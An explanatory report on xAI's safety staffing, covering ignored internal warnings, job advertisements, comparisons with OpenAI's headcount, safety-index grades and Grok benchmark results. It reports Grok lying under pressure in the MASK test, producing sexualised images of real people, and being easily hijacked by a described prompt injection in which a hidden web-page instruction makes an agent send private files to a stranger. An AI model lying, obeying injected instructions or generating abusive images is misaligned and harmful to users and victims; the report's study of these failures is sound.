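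The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are fairly easy to identify at a company with a safety team, but where safety is everyone's job, an engineer who reports a danger might first have to prove that her job included this work. The older rules would still protect her if she reported what she reasonably believed was a breach of the law.

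The White House accord that xAI and five other companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A committee of SpaceX's board could not resist Musk for long, but it could make him go on record when he overrules its advice, which he does not have to do in a group chat.

### When objections succeeded

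Few internal objections at xAI have become public, and most of those come from one plaintiff. Cases where someone fixed a problem before launch are probably under-represented, because people rarely leak them.

| Objection | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim asks for more safety resources, December 2024 | No known increase at the time | Allegation in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
| Kim and others want guardrails in Grok 4, July 2025 | Ba resisted; xAI released the model without a safety report | The resistance is an allegation; the missing report is public |
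| Kim asks for tougher biological tests and refusal training, July 2025 | xAI described such work in later model cards | The request is an allegation; the cards are public |
| Somebody objects to avoiding EU tests for Grok Code 1, August 2025 | Musk intervened | Allegation |
| Hendrycks opposes Kim's dismissal, September 2025 | Ba went ahead | Allegation |
| X's safety teams warn about image tools, dates unknown | xAI put the tools into X in December 2025 | Two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues |
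| Regulators and the public object to sexualised images, January 2026 | xAI restricted the tools, though not completely | Company announcements and press tests |

Kim may have achieved more than his lawyers acknowledge. xAI adopted its first framework and published its first model cards a month after his July request, and its refusal training and weapons filters were in place by November. Mu and his colleagues may have planned these measures before Kim spoke up. Either way, someone at xAI was able to get safeguards built, though that is easier than getting a launch delayed.

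### The warnings from X's safety teams

The warnings about image tools are the clearest case of an objection that failed. X's safety teams told management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and the tools later did.

xAI's managers did not need a specialist to see that they were doing something their competitors had decided against. Most AI companies had avoided letting people make realistic pictures of real people when they first launched image tools. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on online platforms, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other AI service for altering images.

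Siddiqui and colleagues write that xAI ignored the warnings. They do not say when the teams gave the warnings, which managers received them or how those managers replied. The managers may have passed them on to xAI and failed to persuade it, or they may have judged that existing filters were enough. If the messages still exist, the regulators investigating X and xAI could ask for them, and a written warning would make it hard for either company to claim that it could not have foreseen the abuse.

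In his public defence in January, Musk said that if somebody manipulated Grok into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately." Such a fix does little for a woman whose altered photograph is already circulating. The first restriction xAI adopted that month limited image generation to paying accounts. It needed no new technology, so anyone with the authority to impose it could have done so before the December launch.

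## Whether safety hiring grew after Grok's failures

xAI advertised many safety jobs after Grok's failures, but there is little evidence that it filled them. Most of the posts on catastrophic risk date from 2025, and those from 2026 are mainly about abusive or illegal content. Two of the jobs that the Washington Post described as part of the response to the image scandal were on offer before the scandal began.

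### From February to September 2025

The first failure, the February 2025 instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump, led to no known recruitment. An xAI advertisement for an *AI Safety Engineer* had already appeared on a job site by November 2024, so a safety vacancy later in 2025 is not necessarily a reaction to a scandal.

After the "white genocide" replies in May, xAI promised on X to set up a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with bad answers its automated systems had missed, but did not say how many people the team would have. Two months later, the company said that the faulty update behind the "MechaHitler" posts had been live for 16 hours. Such a team should have noticed the posts within minutes. Either xAI had not yet set it up, or its members saw the posts but lacked the authority to switch Grok off, or they needed most of the 16 hours to find the cause.

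xAI's safety job advertisements changed soon after Grok's July failure. Until 22 July, xAI's *AI Engineer & Researcher* advertised a general job in "Safety & Societal Impact", covering weapons risks, political bias, misinformation and systems that act on their own. Three days after a job site removed it, advertisements for two narrower jobs appeared. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* (2025) covered work to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The other job was in alignment, which means making a model behave as its makers intend. One site listed it under the old title, *AI Engineer & Researcher*, and the full text survives as xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)*. Its duties included measuring whether Grok deceives people, flatters them or seeks power.

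The timing fits a response to "MechaHitler", but there are other explanations. Researchers at rival companies were criticising xAI that month for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and new European duties for general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August. xAI may have split one advertisement in two because it had a second vacancy, or just to describe the same work more clearly.

For the older post, xAI asked for people who had studied the risks or social effects of advanced AI, and one interview covered safety problems. For the two new posts, it asked for strong software engineers with experience of post-training or testing models, and it replaced the safety interview with general technical sessions. It also dropped political and social bias from the list of subjects, although Devin Kim was studying that at the company. xAI may have thought that "truth-seeking", which it did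 list, covered the subject.

These advertisements did not produce a visibly larger team. Kim, who joined in July, came from another job at xAI and had left by September. The Post put the team at two or three people for most of 2025, so it could have added at most one recruit in that time unless somebody else left.

xAI also said it would hire more tutors to work on safety. After laying off about 500 tutors in September 2025, it announced that it would increase its specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and "safety". According to Jacobs, in *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 in overnight restructuring*, the company had more than 1,500 tutors of all kinds at its peak and did not say how many of those it dismissed it would replace. The tests it gave staff before the cuts included one on Grok's safety and another on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.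 Some of the specialists it wanted may therefore have done real safety work. By June 2026, however, the whole team numbered in the hundreds, and Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) mentions hiring slowdowns and departures in the training operation.

### The recruiting push after the image scandal

In February 2026, Siddiqui and colleagues reported in the Post that xAI had "made a push" to recruit more people to its AI safety team after the scandal. They also mentioned advertisements for new safety roles, including an engineering job on abuse, spam and child safety, and for a manager to handle law enforcement.

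The quoted wording matches xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Trust and Safety* (2025), which a job site dates to 8 December, three weeks before the surge in sexualised images. An almost identical advertisement, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety Post Training* (2025), had appeared on 14 October. The advertisement for the law-enforcement job, xAI's *Manager, Law Enforcement Response Team* (2025), also predates the surge. It dates from 20 December, and a copy on another site seems to go back to October.

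Siddiqui and colleagues may have seen a later reposting, and xAI may have tried harder to fill these jobs once regulators were investigating it. But the company had decided it wanted these people before the scandal. It could also have been replacing people it had just lost. Most of the December advertisements came shortly after X's reported layoffs in November and the departures three safety leaders announced in early December. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Product Safety* (2025) is dated 10 December, days after the head of product safety said he was leaving.

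The engineering post was also on a different team from the one Siddiqui and colleagues had counted. The engineer would join a group called Applied Safety and enforce X's terms of service, so hiring for this role would not have added to the two or three specialists in catastrophic risk.

There is some evidence that xAI pushed to hire for the specialist team itself. In about mid-January 2026, a job site again listed xAI's Safety (Security) post, which covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. The site marked the job closed a day later. xAI may have filled the post, but job sites also close listings when the link to the employer's page stops working.

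All of this is consistent with a former employee's claim to The Verge in February that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. He had already left, and an engineer who applied in January might not have started work until the spring.

### The jobs on offer

xAI's advertisements survive mostly as copies on other companies' job sites. These are a sample of what it offered, and a post that no site copied would be missing. The table groups near-identical advertisements together. Dates are when xAI posted a job or when a copy showed it.

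| Post | Date | Team | Main duties | Level and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety & Societal Impact | Removed 22 July 2025 | Not named | Tests for weapons risks, bias and autonomous behaviour | Experienced researcher; $180,000–440,000 |
| Safety (Security) | 25 July 2025; January 2026 | Not named | Preventing catastrophic misuse; resisting attacks on the model | Engineer or researcher; $180,000–440,000 |
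| Safety (Alignment) | 25 July 2025 | Not named | Measuring and reducing deception, flattery and power-seeking | Engineer or researcher; $180,000–440,000 |
| Safety Post Training, later Trust and Safety | 14 October and 8 December 2025 | Applied Safety | Software to detect abuse, spam, fraud and child-safety violations | Engineer, five years' experience; $200,000–350,000 |
| Reasoning (Alignment) | December 2025 | Reasoning, by its title | Training Grok to follow its design; reducing deception | Engineer; $180,000–440,000 |
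| Product Safety | 10 December 2025 | Product Safety | AI tools to keep products safe, including for pictures and other media | Engineer |
| Manager, Law Enforcement Response | 20 December 2025 | Safety | Running a global team that processes legal requests | Manager, preferably with 8–10 years' experience |
| Manager, Safety Operations | March to June 2026 | Safety Operations | Enforcing rules on X and Grok; appeals; labelling | Manager |
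| Senior analyst, child safety | April and August 2026 | Safety Operations | Acting on child abuse material; improving Grok's detection of it | Senior analyst |
| Imagine Safety | 1 June to 27 October 2026 | Imagine | Filters, monitoring and tests for generated pictures, video and sound | Engineer; $180,000–440,000 |
| Analyst, Law Enforcement Response | 4 August 2026 | Law Enforcement Response | Work on legal requests | Analyst |
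| Program Manager, Harmful Activity | 18 August 2026 | Safety Integrity | Standards for detecting and handling abuse | Five years' experience; $110,000–145,000 |
| Senior Security Engineer, AI Governance | Seen August 2026 | Security compliance | Audits and risk reviews, including of new models | Eight years' experience; $152,000–258,000 |

All the known safety jobs that xAI first advertised between March and August 2026 deal with abuse, illegal content or requests from the authorities. In 2025 the jobs were split more evenly between this work and work on catastrophic risk and alignment, and for a few weeks that summer the larger share dealt with catastrophic risk and alignment.

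Several of the later jobs relate much more closely to the image scandal than the December ones do. In April 2026, xAI advertised for a *Senior Analyst* in the group that deals with child sexual exploitation, and wanted proven expertise in abuse material, including the risks of AI-generated content. That summer's version of the listing required at least three years' work in child safety, criminal investigation or a similar field, according to SpaceXSI.

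The closest match is xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a product safety engineer on the Imagine team, which works on Grok's image generator. The engineer would build moderation that works while Grok is making a picture, measure how often it produces deepfakes, and respond to incidents. xAI advertised the job on 1 June, five months after the worst of the scandal and a year after users began complaining about such edits.

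The Safety Operations manager job comes closest to the monitoring team xAI promised in May 2025. The manager would work either Tuesday to Saturday or Sunday to Thursday, which suggests that xAI needs managers on duty every day. xAI preferred but did not require experience leading red-teaming. The job covers X as well as Grok, so much of the work would be ordinary moderation.

xAI's *Program Manager, Harmful Activity* (2026) would set standards for detecting abuse and make sure that every task had a clear owner. This could help with a problem X's safety staff had described, that they did not know which xAI team to contact. Another recruit would help to process legal requests, for which xAI posted xAI's *Analyst, Law Enforcement Response Team* (2026) in August. X's *Manager, Law Enforcement Response Team* places that team within X's Safety group. Its work matters to victims, but it usually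 begins after someone has committed a crime.

xAI's *Sr. Security Engineer* is the nearest of the later advertisements to work on the risks of the models themselves. The engineer would review new models before release, keep the company in line with the EU's AI Act, and "distinguish meaningful business risk from compliance theater". Musk might enjoy the last phrase. But the required experience is in security audits, and an auditor can confirm that xAI ran a biology test without being able to judge whether it was a good one.

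Job titles are a poor guide to whether safety hiring grew. The duties of the "Safety Post Training" job are mostly about moderation on X, although the title suggests teaching Grok to refuse dangerous requests. The advertisement also gives the location as both Palo Alto and Manila, so someone probably put it together in a hurry. By 14 December 2025 xAI had stopped taking applications for Safety (Alignment), and that month it had a very similar post, *Member of Technical Staff, Reasoning (Alignment)*, which kept most of the work but dropped "safety" from the title. Norman Mu, who led safety work in post-training and reasoning, had just announced that he was leaving, so this could be another replacement.

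### What an advertisement can show

A job advertisement is fairly good evidence of what a company wants done. xAI had little reason to describe deepfake filters in such detail unless somebody there thought the company needed them. An advertisement is much weaker evidence that anyone does the work, because the company may find nobody suitable, change its mind, or hire someone who leaves within months.

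One advertisement can also lead to several hires, or only replace someone who left. If X dismisses ten moderation engineers and then hires four, outsiders see four new safety jobs even though the team has shrunk by six. xAI can also recruit without advertising, as it did when Kim moved to the safety team. Unadvertised recruitment may matter more for specialists in AI risk than for moderators, because the specialists are a small group who often know one another.

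The dates on job sites may also be unreliable. One site recorded the Trust and Safety post as closed on 8 February 2026, but a copy on another site still listed it as open in March, possibly because the page had not been updated. The Safety Operations job was open for at least 12 weeks, from late March to mid-June, and a copy from October showed it as closed. xAI could have filled the job or stopped trying to fill it.

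The Imagine Safety job stayed open longer still, appearing on a job site for nearly five months, from 1 June to 27 October. Perhaps few people with the right skills wanted it, or xAI kept the advertisement up indefinitely in case another good engineer applied. Slow interviews are an unlikely explanation, since xAI says in its advertisements for other technical safety posts that it aims to finish the main interviews within a week. American export rules also limit who can apply for some of the operations jobs, requiring candidates to be citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, or to be able to get government permission.

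### Evidence of actual hires

No news report from 2026 seems to name anyone xAI hired for a safety post. The best-known appointment to a related role is that of Jack Garabedian, who became head of the human data team in June. At SpaceX he had worked on customer operations, satellite internet deployments in Ukraine and putting Grok into customer support. His team's labelling can affect how safely Grok behaves, but his job was not a safety post, and he replaced another manager.

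The lack of named hires is weak evidence that there were none, because journalists rarely report the hiring of ordinary engineers. Personal profiles are a better source, and they helped to identify members of the 2025 team. xAI could resolve the question by publishing how many safety staff it has hired. Its June 2026 promise to hire safety researchers doesn't show that it has done so.

Departures are better documented than safety hires. Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) relays reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers, including leaders in coding and voice, had left between the SpaceX merger and May 2026. At least 11 went to Meta and seven to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The article gives no figure for how many had worked on safety. But engineers who leave take knowledge of how Grok works, which any new safety specialist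 would need.

### The Imagine layoffs of November 2026

In November 2026 the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which cites people familiar with the situation. Infobae reports that a small group stayed to maintain the product, so accounts that the whole team was dissolved may be slightly exaggerated. SpaceX had not confirmed the cuts when these reports appeared.

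The reported motive was commercial. Generating video takes far more computing power than generating text, Grok Imagine trailed the best competing models in independent tests, and managers wanted to focus on coding tools and Grok Bot, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself. Nothing in either account suggests that the company was trying to get rid of safety staff.

Neither account says whether safety engineers were among the 60. The Imagine Safety job was advertised as part of that team, so anyone hired for it would have been at risk. xAI might have kept that person, since blocking illegal pictures is a large part of maintaining an image generator. The job may also have been unfilled, because xAI was still advertising it about two weeks before the layoffs.

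The cuts affect safety even if every safety engineer stayed. Grok Imagine remained available to the public, and people will keep finding new ways round its filters. A safety engineer who discovers one often needs help from the people who built the generator, and most of them have gone. But a team that only maintains a product will release fewer new features, and a new feature, editing on X, set off the surge in December 2025.

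### Content safety and catastrophic risk

The case for growth is stronger in content safety. In 2026 xAI advertised jobs dealing with child abuse material, generated images and harmful activity on X, and some of them closely matched Grok's earlier failures. It probably hired at least a few people, since it would be odd to advertise so many jobs for months and fill none. But the total may not have risen. The company had cut a team that worked partly on trust and safety in November 2025, and it cut the Imagine team a year later, so the new staff may have replaced only some of the people lost.

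There is no good evidence that safety hiring for catastrophic risk grew. The AI safety team still had no more than two or three people after the two posts of July 2025, and Mu left that December. The Safety (Security) job listing reappeared briefly in January 2026, but a copy from July shows that xAI was no longer accepting applications. The best indirect sign of a larger team is the Grok 4.6 model card of August 2026, which reports much more testing than the 2025 cards. A few new specialists could explain the increase, but so could better software and xAI's use of outside evaluators.

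## How xAI's safety staffing compares with its rivals'

xAI had far fewer safety specialists than OpenAI, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. The starkest contrast is between about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but comparing similar teams gives a ratio of roughly ten to one or somewhat more. The difference shows up more clearly in outside ratings of the company than in tests of Grok itself.

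### OpenAI's 200

The figure of 200 comes from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. By mid-May 2026 he had testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the company's safety record was an issue. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live update from The Verge's coverage of the trial, lists the groups he described:

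- Safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations.
- Preparedness, which deals with OpenAI's framework for severe risks.
- Alignment, which helps to train models to "align with human values".
- Model policy, which develops the model spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave.
- Other teams that focus on investigations.

Kolter was well placed to know the number, and he gave it in court. But OpenAI was defending its record, so he had a reason to define safety work broadly. The update is only a few sentences long and does not specify whether he counted contractors or people who spend part of their time on safety. It also omits the size of OpenAI's total workforce.

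### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute sends a questionnaire to the companies it grades before every edition of its safety index. In one question, the institute asks for the name and purpose of any team that works mainly on technical AI safety, and the approximate number of full-time technical staff on that team.

xAI answered it in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published that July, the company lists three people under "AI Safety Engineer", who did long-term research and also worked on filters and on preventing jailbreaks. It lists one more person under "Product Safety".

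xAI supplied this number itself and had no reason to understate it, so it is better evidence than anything a former employee has said. It matches the top of the Washington Post's range of two or three. The product safety group was the most likely to have been responsible for Grok's image filters. Vincent Stark led that group until December 2025, and he may have been its only technical member that summer. The institute asked only about technical staff, so xAI could also have had policy writers or analysts whom it didn't count.

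The company then became less forthcoming. For the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI answered other questions but apparently left the one on staffing blank. When asked in July whether it had a plan to keep a human-level AI controllable, it had replied that it was working on one, but in December it answered only "No". It did not return the questionnaire for the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for the first time since the index began, perhaps because whoever used to fill it in had left.

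xAI's rivals have not been much more open about numbers. OpenAI named its safety teams in the later surveys but never gave their size. In 2026 Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams, and Meta named a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and an AI security team. Neither gave a number, and Google DeepMind seems to have skipped the question. Nor is xAI the only company that leaves researchers to find things out for themselves. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a separate rating, the researchers had to collect Anthropic's information by hand as well as xAI's.

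Apart from xAI, only the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave a figure for its technical safety staff. It refused to give one in July 2025, calling the matter confidential, but in December it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. In 2026 it reported "10+", but that figure covered one Safety Center that works on product safety. Z.ai may have halved its safety staff, or it may only have counted fewer teams.

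The table gives each company's latest figure or answer. The shares for OpenAI assume a workforce of 5,000, purely for illustration.

| Company | Date | People | Who gave the figure | Work covered | Share of total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By May 2026 | About 200 | Kolter, in court | Guardrails, evaluations, severe risks, alignment, model policy, investigations | 4%, if OpenAI had 5,000 staff |
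| OpenAI "or other rivals" | 2025 | "Dozens" | Siddiqui and colleagues | Teams similar to xAI's AI safety team | 0.5% for two dozen people, on the same assumption |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | No number | Its answer to the Future of Life Institute | Alignment, interpretability, red-teaming, safeguards | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Spring 2026 | Apparently no answer | Future of Life Institute | Unknown | Unknown |
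| Meta | Spring 2026 | No number | Its answer to the Future of Life Institute | Preparedness, red-teaming, alignment, AI security | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Spring 2026 | 10 or more | Its answer to the Future of Life Institute | Product safety | Unknown |
| xAI | July 2025 | 4 | Its answer to the Future of Life Institute | Three in AI safety, one in product safety | 1.3% of about 300 staff, leaving out tutors |

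### Why 200 against three is misleading

The figure of 200 suggests that OpenAI had 67 to 100 times as many specialists as xAI, which had two or three. But Kolter described at least five groups at OpenAI. If the 200 were split evenly among five groups, each would have 40 people, 13 to 20 times the size of xAI's team. Real groups are never that even, but most of the apparent gap comes from comparing five groups at OpenAI with one at xAI.

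Counting xAI's staff more broadly also lowers the ratio. Adding its one product safety engineer brings the total to four and the ratio down to 50 to one. A count as broad as Kolter's would also include whoever worked on Grok's personality and some of the Safety Operations staff who enforce the rules on X and Grok. Nobody has published a number for them. If they added ten people, OpenAI's lead would shrink to about 14 to one.

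The dates don't match either. xAI's figures are for 2025 and Kolter's is for 2026, and OpenAI may have hired many people in between.

In the Post, Siddiqui and colleagues describe xAI's team as a fraction of "the dozens of staffers on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals". This is the nearest thing to a fair comparison because it covers the same kind of work in the same year. Two dozen people would be eight to 12 times as many as xAI's two or three, and four dozen would be 16 to 24 times as many.

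"Dozens" is still vague, and "other rivals" could mean any of several companies. It is also unclear who made the comparison. If it was the two people who described xAI's team, they may have known about other companies only by hearsay, though safety researchers often change employers and tend to know one another. Kolter's total gives the estimate some support, since it averages 40 people per group, which fits "dozens".

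xAI compares better with its rivals when its safety team is measured as a share of staff. Its three specialists were about 1% of the roughly 300 employees, excluding tutors, that it had in March 2025. If a rival had 40 specialists among 5,000 employees, the share would be 0.8%. On that assumption, xAI's specialist team was small mainly because the company was small.

This defence is weaker for safety staff as a whole. The four people xAI listed made up 1.3% of those 300 employees. OpenAI would need about 15,000 employees for its 200 safety staff to be the same share, and it is much smaller than that. Being smaller also doesn't reduce the number of dangers a company has to test for.

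### Testers from outside

A company can make up for a small safety team by paying or inviting outsiders, who aren't included in its headcount, to test its models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested it, as did Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta listed eight outside organisations for its Muse Spark model, and Google DeepMind listed three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, the version the Future of Life Institute examined, did not specify any outside testing before release.

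The companies also differ in what they pay outsiders to find. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and in the spring of 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got past its biological safeguards. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, but its programme excludes model behaviour and AI safety, so it would pay nothing for a report of how to make Grok explain a nerve agent.

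In early 2026, xAI's safety team was smaller than its rivals' and appeared to get the least outside help. It began to get more in August, when xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6.

### The teams OpenAI closed

Safety staffing at xAI's rivals has changed over time. In 2024 OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and its AGI readiness team, which prepared for AI that can match people at most tasks. Rosie Campbell had joined the readiness team in 2021 (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). She testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). OpenAI reportedly broke up a third group, mission alignment, in early 2026 and moved its members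 to other work.

Kolter gave OpenAI's answer in court, saying that other teams now do some of the research that the superalignment and readiness teams used to do. That could be true even if much of the research had stopped. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to rebuild the safety capacity it had lost.

Reorganisations like these are another reason for caution about the figure of 200. If OpenAI moves a researcher from work on controlling future systems to building filters for next month's product, she still counts towards the 200, even though nobody may be doing her old job. Musk could fairly cite this as a problem with judging a company by its safety department.

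Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit and warned of the risks in the same week that two former employees told The Verge that xAI did next to no safety work. OpenAI could absorb such losses better than xAI because it still had about 200 people working on safety, by Kolter's count, whereas xAI lost about a third of its specialist team each time somebody left.

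### How outside experts grade xAI

If staffing matters, independent judges should rate companies with more safety staff higher. The Future of Life Institute's panel of academics and policy experts grades companies in six areas on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D in December 2025, with 1.17 points. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies, far behind Anthropic (2.67) and Google DeepMind (2.08) and just ahead of Z.ai and Meta. In July 2026 xAI failed, with 0.65 points, while Anthropic's score hardly changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, in a field that now had nine companies.

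| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | C | B |
| Information sharing | C | D | B- | B+ |
| Overall | D | F | C | C+ |

The 2026 report finds "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and advises the company to build one. It also calls xAI's thresholds for dangerous capabilities effectively non-binding, because no procedure links a breach to a release decision. The failing grade for current harms is largely due to the sexualised images of January.

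These grades fit the view that xAI's small staff has held it back, but they cannot prove it, because they partly measure staffing. In 2026, for example, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher marks because both had dedicated safety teams. The grades also depend on openness, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company returned the questionnaire. xAI did not, so it lost marks on that indicator and gave reviewers none of the answers that might have earned it marks on others. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the panel did not consider the framework xAI adopted at the end of that month or its much fuller report on Grok 4.6.

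Safety headcount corresponds poorly to grade at the three companies for which the institute has both figures, though three are too few to establish a pattern. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical safety staff in December 2025 and scored 1.12, marginally below xAI, which had reported four that summer.

No company, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored above a C+. OpenAI had about 200 people working on safety, but it had weaknesses that more staff would not fix. The panel criticised it for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisory group, and OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

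### How Grok does in tests

Tests of the models are a better check, because a model's score does not depend on whether its maker fills in forms. The Future of Life Institute collected results in May 2026 for Grok 4.3 and the leading models of the time, but had none for Meta's Muse Spark.

| Test | Better score | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Grok 4.3 (xAI) |
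|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety: refusing harmful requests, avoiding bias | Higher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench: refusing what laws and company policies forbid | Higher | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hazardous virology questions | Lower | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 43.9 |
| Attacks on AI agents | Lower | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 | 90.1 |
| MASK: lying under pressure | Lower | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 48.3 |
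| Needless harm in text adventure games | Lower | 20.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 3.9 |

Grok did about as well as Gemini on the two broad tests of refusal and clearly worse than OpenAI's model. Google is a vastly larger company, so a tie with it is respectable for xAI. The tie may even overstate Gemini's performance, because Gemini scored zero on the social bias test, one of the five parts of HELM Safety, and its published average is correct only if one ignores that zero. The bias test requires answers in an exact form, and Gemini probably got the form wrong. Grok scored 0.63 on it, against 0.99 for Claude. Devin Kim was studying Grok's bias when xAI dismissed him, so Grok's low score could be the result of nobody continuing his work, but the strict marking could also explain part of it.

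Grok stands out on virology. The institute describes this test as measuring refusals, but it treats a lower number as better, so the scores must show how often a model answers questions that experts think it should refuse. Grok answered about 44% of them, nearly the same as Claude and far fewer than GPT-5.5 or Gemini. xAI's December 2025 framework covered biology in more detail than anything else, and that seems to have helped, so three or four people can evidently do good work on a danger they concentrate on.

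LatchBio found that other companies' models depend on separate moderation systems much more than Grok does. If the virology test was run without those systems, it makes OpenAI and Google look more careless than they are in practice.

Grok was by far the weakest of the four at resisting attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. For instance, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent reading the page sends the user's private files to a stranger. Defending against this takes continual work because attackers change their methods, and a very small team might neglect it. Grok 4.3's score is also a worrying sign for xAI's plans, since the company has been moving towards products that act on their own.

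Grok 4.3 lied under pressure 48.3% of the time, nearly five times the rate of GPT-5.5 and just within the 50% limit in the xAI framework then in force. xAI reported a rate of 0.67% for its next major version, Grok 4.5. Better training could explain the drop, but xAI may also have run the test differently, for example by instructing the model to be honest.

The last four tests in the table come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, which has ties to both sides through Hendrycks and Kim. Anyone with access to the models can repeat its tests.

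None of these tests covers image editing, the source of xAI's worst failure. The size of a safety team may have more effect on how many dangers a company has time to consider than on how well it handles the ones it does consider.

### The record claimed for Grok 4.7

xAI has one of the smallest known safety teams, but it claims record results for Grok 4.7 on LatchBio and HackerBench. If those results are right, it now leads the industry at refusing malicious requests in biology and hacking, two of the areas that worry specialists most.

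xAI itself claims that Grok beat other models on HackerBench. Deutscher reports this without giving scores or naming those models, although she does name rivals for the tests of cost, legal work and chip design. xAI also created HackerBench, so it may have trained Grok on similar problems, perhaps by accident.

The biology record is easier to believe because LatchBio is a separate company and Grok had already done well on virology in the spring. The hacking record is harder to reconcile with Grok 4.3's poor results against attacks on agents. But Grok 4.7 is a newer model, and resisting a hijacking attempt is a different skill from refusing a hacker's request.

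A record for refusals can also mean a model refuses too much. To confirm xAI's claim, an outside group would need to run both tests on Grok 4.7 and its current rivals, mix in harmless requests from doctors and security engineers, and publish how often each model refused the harmless ones too.
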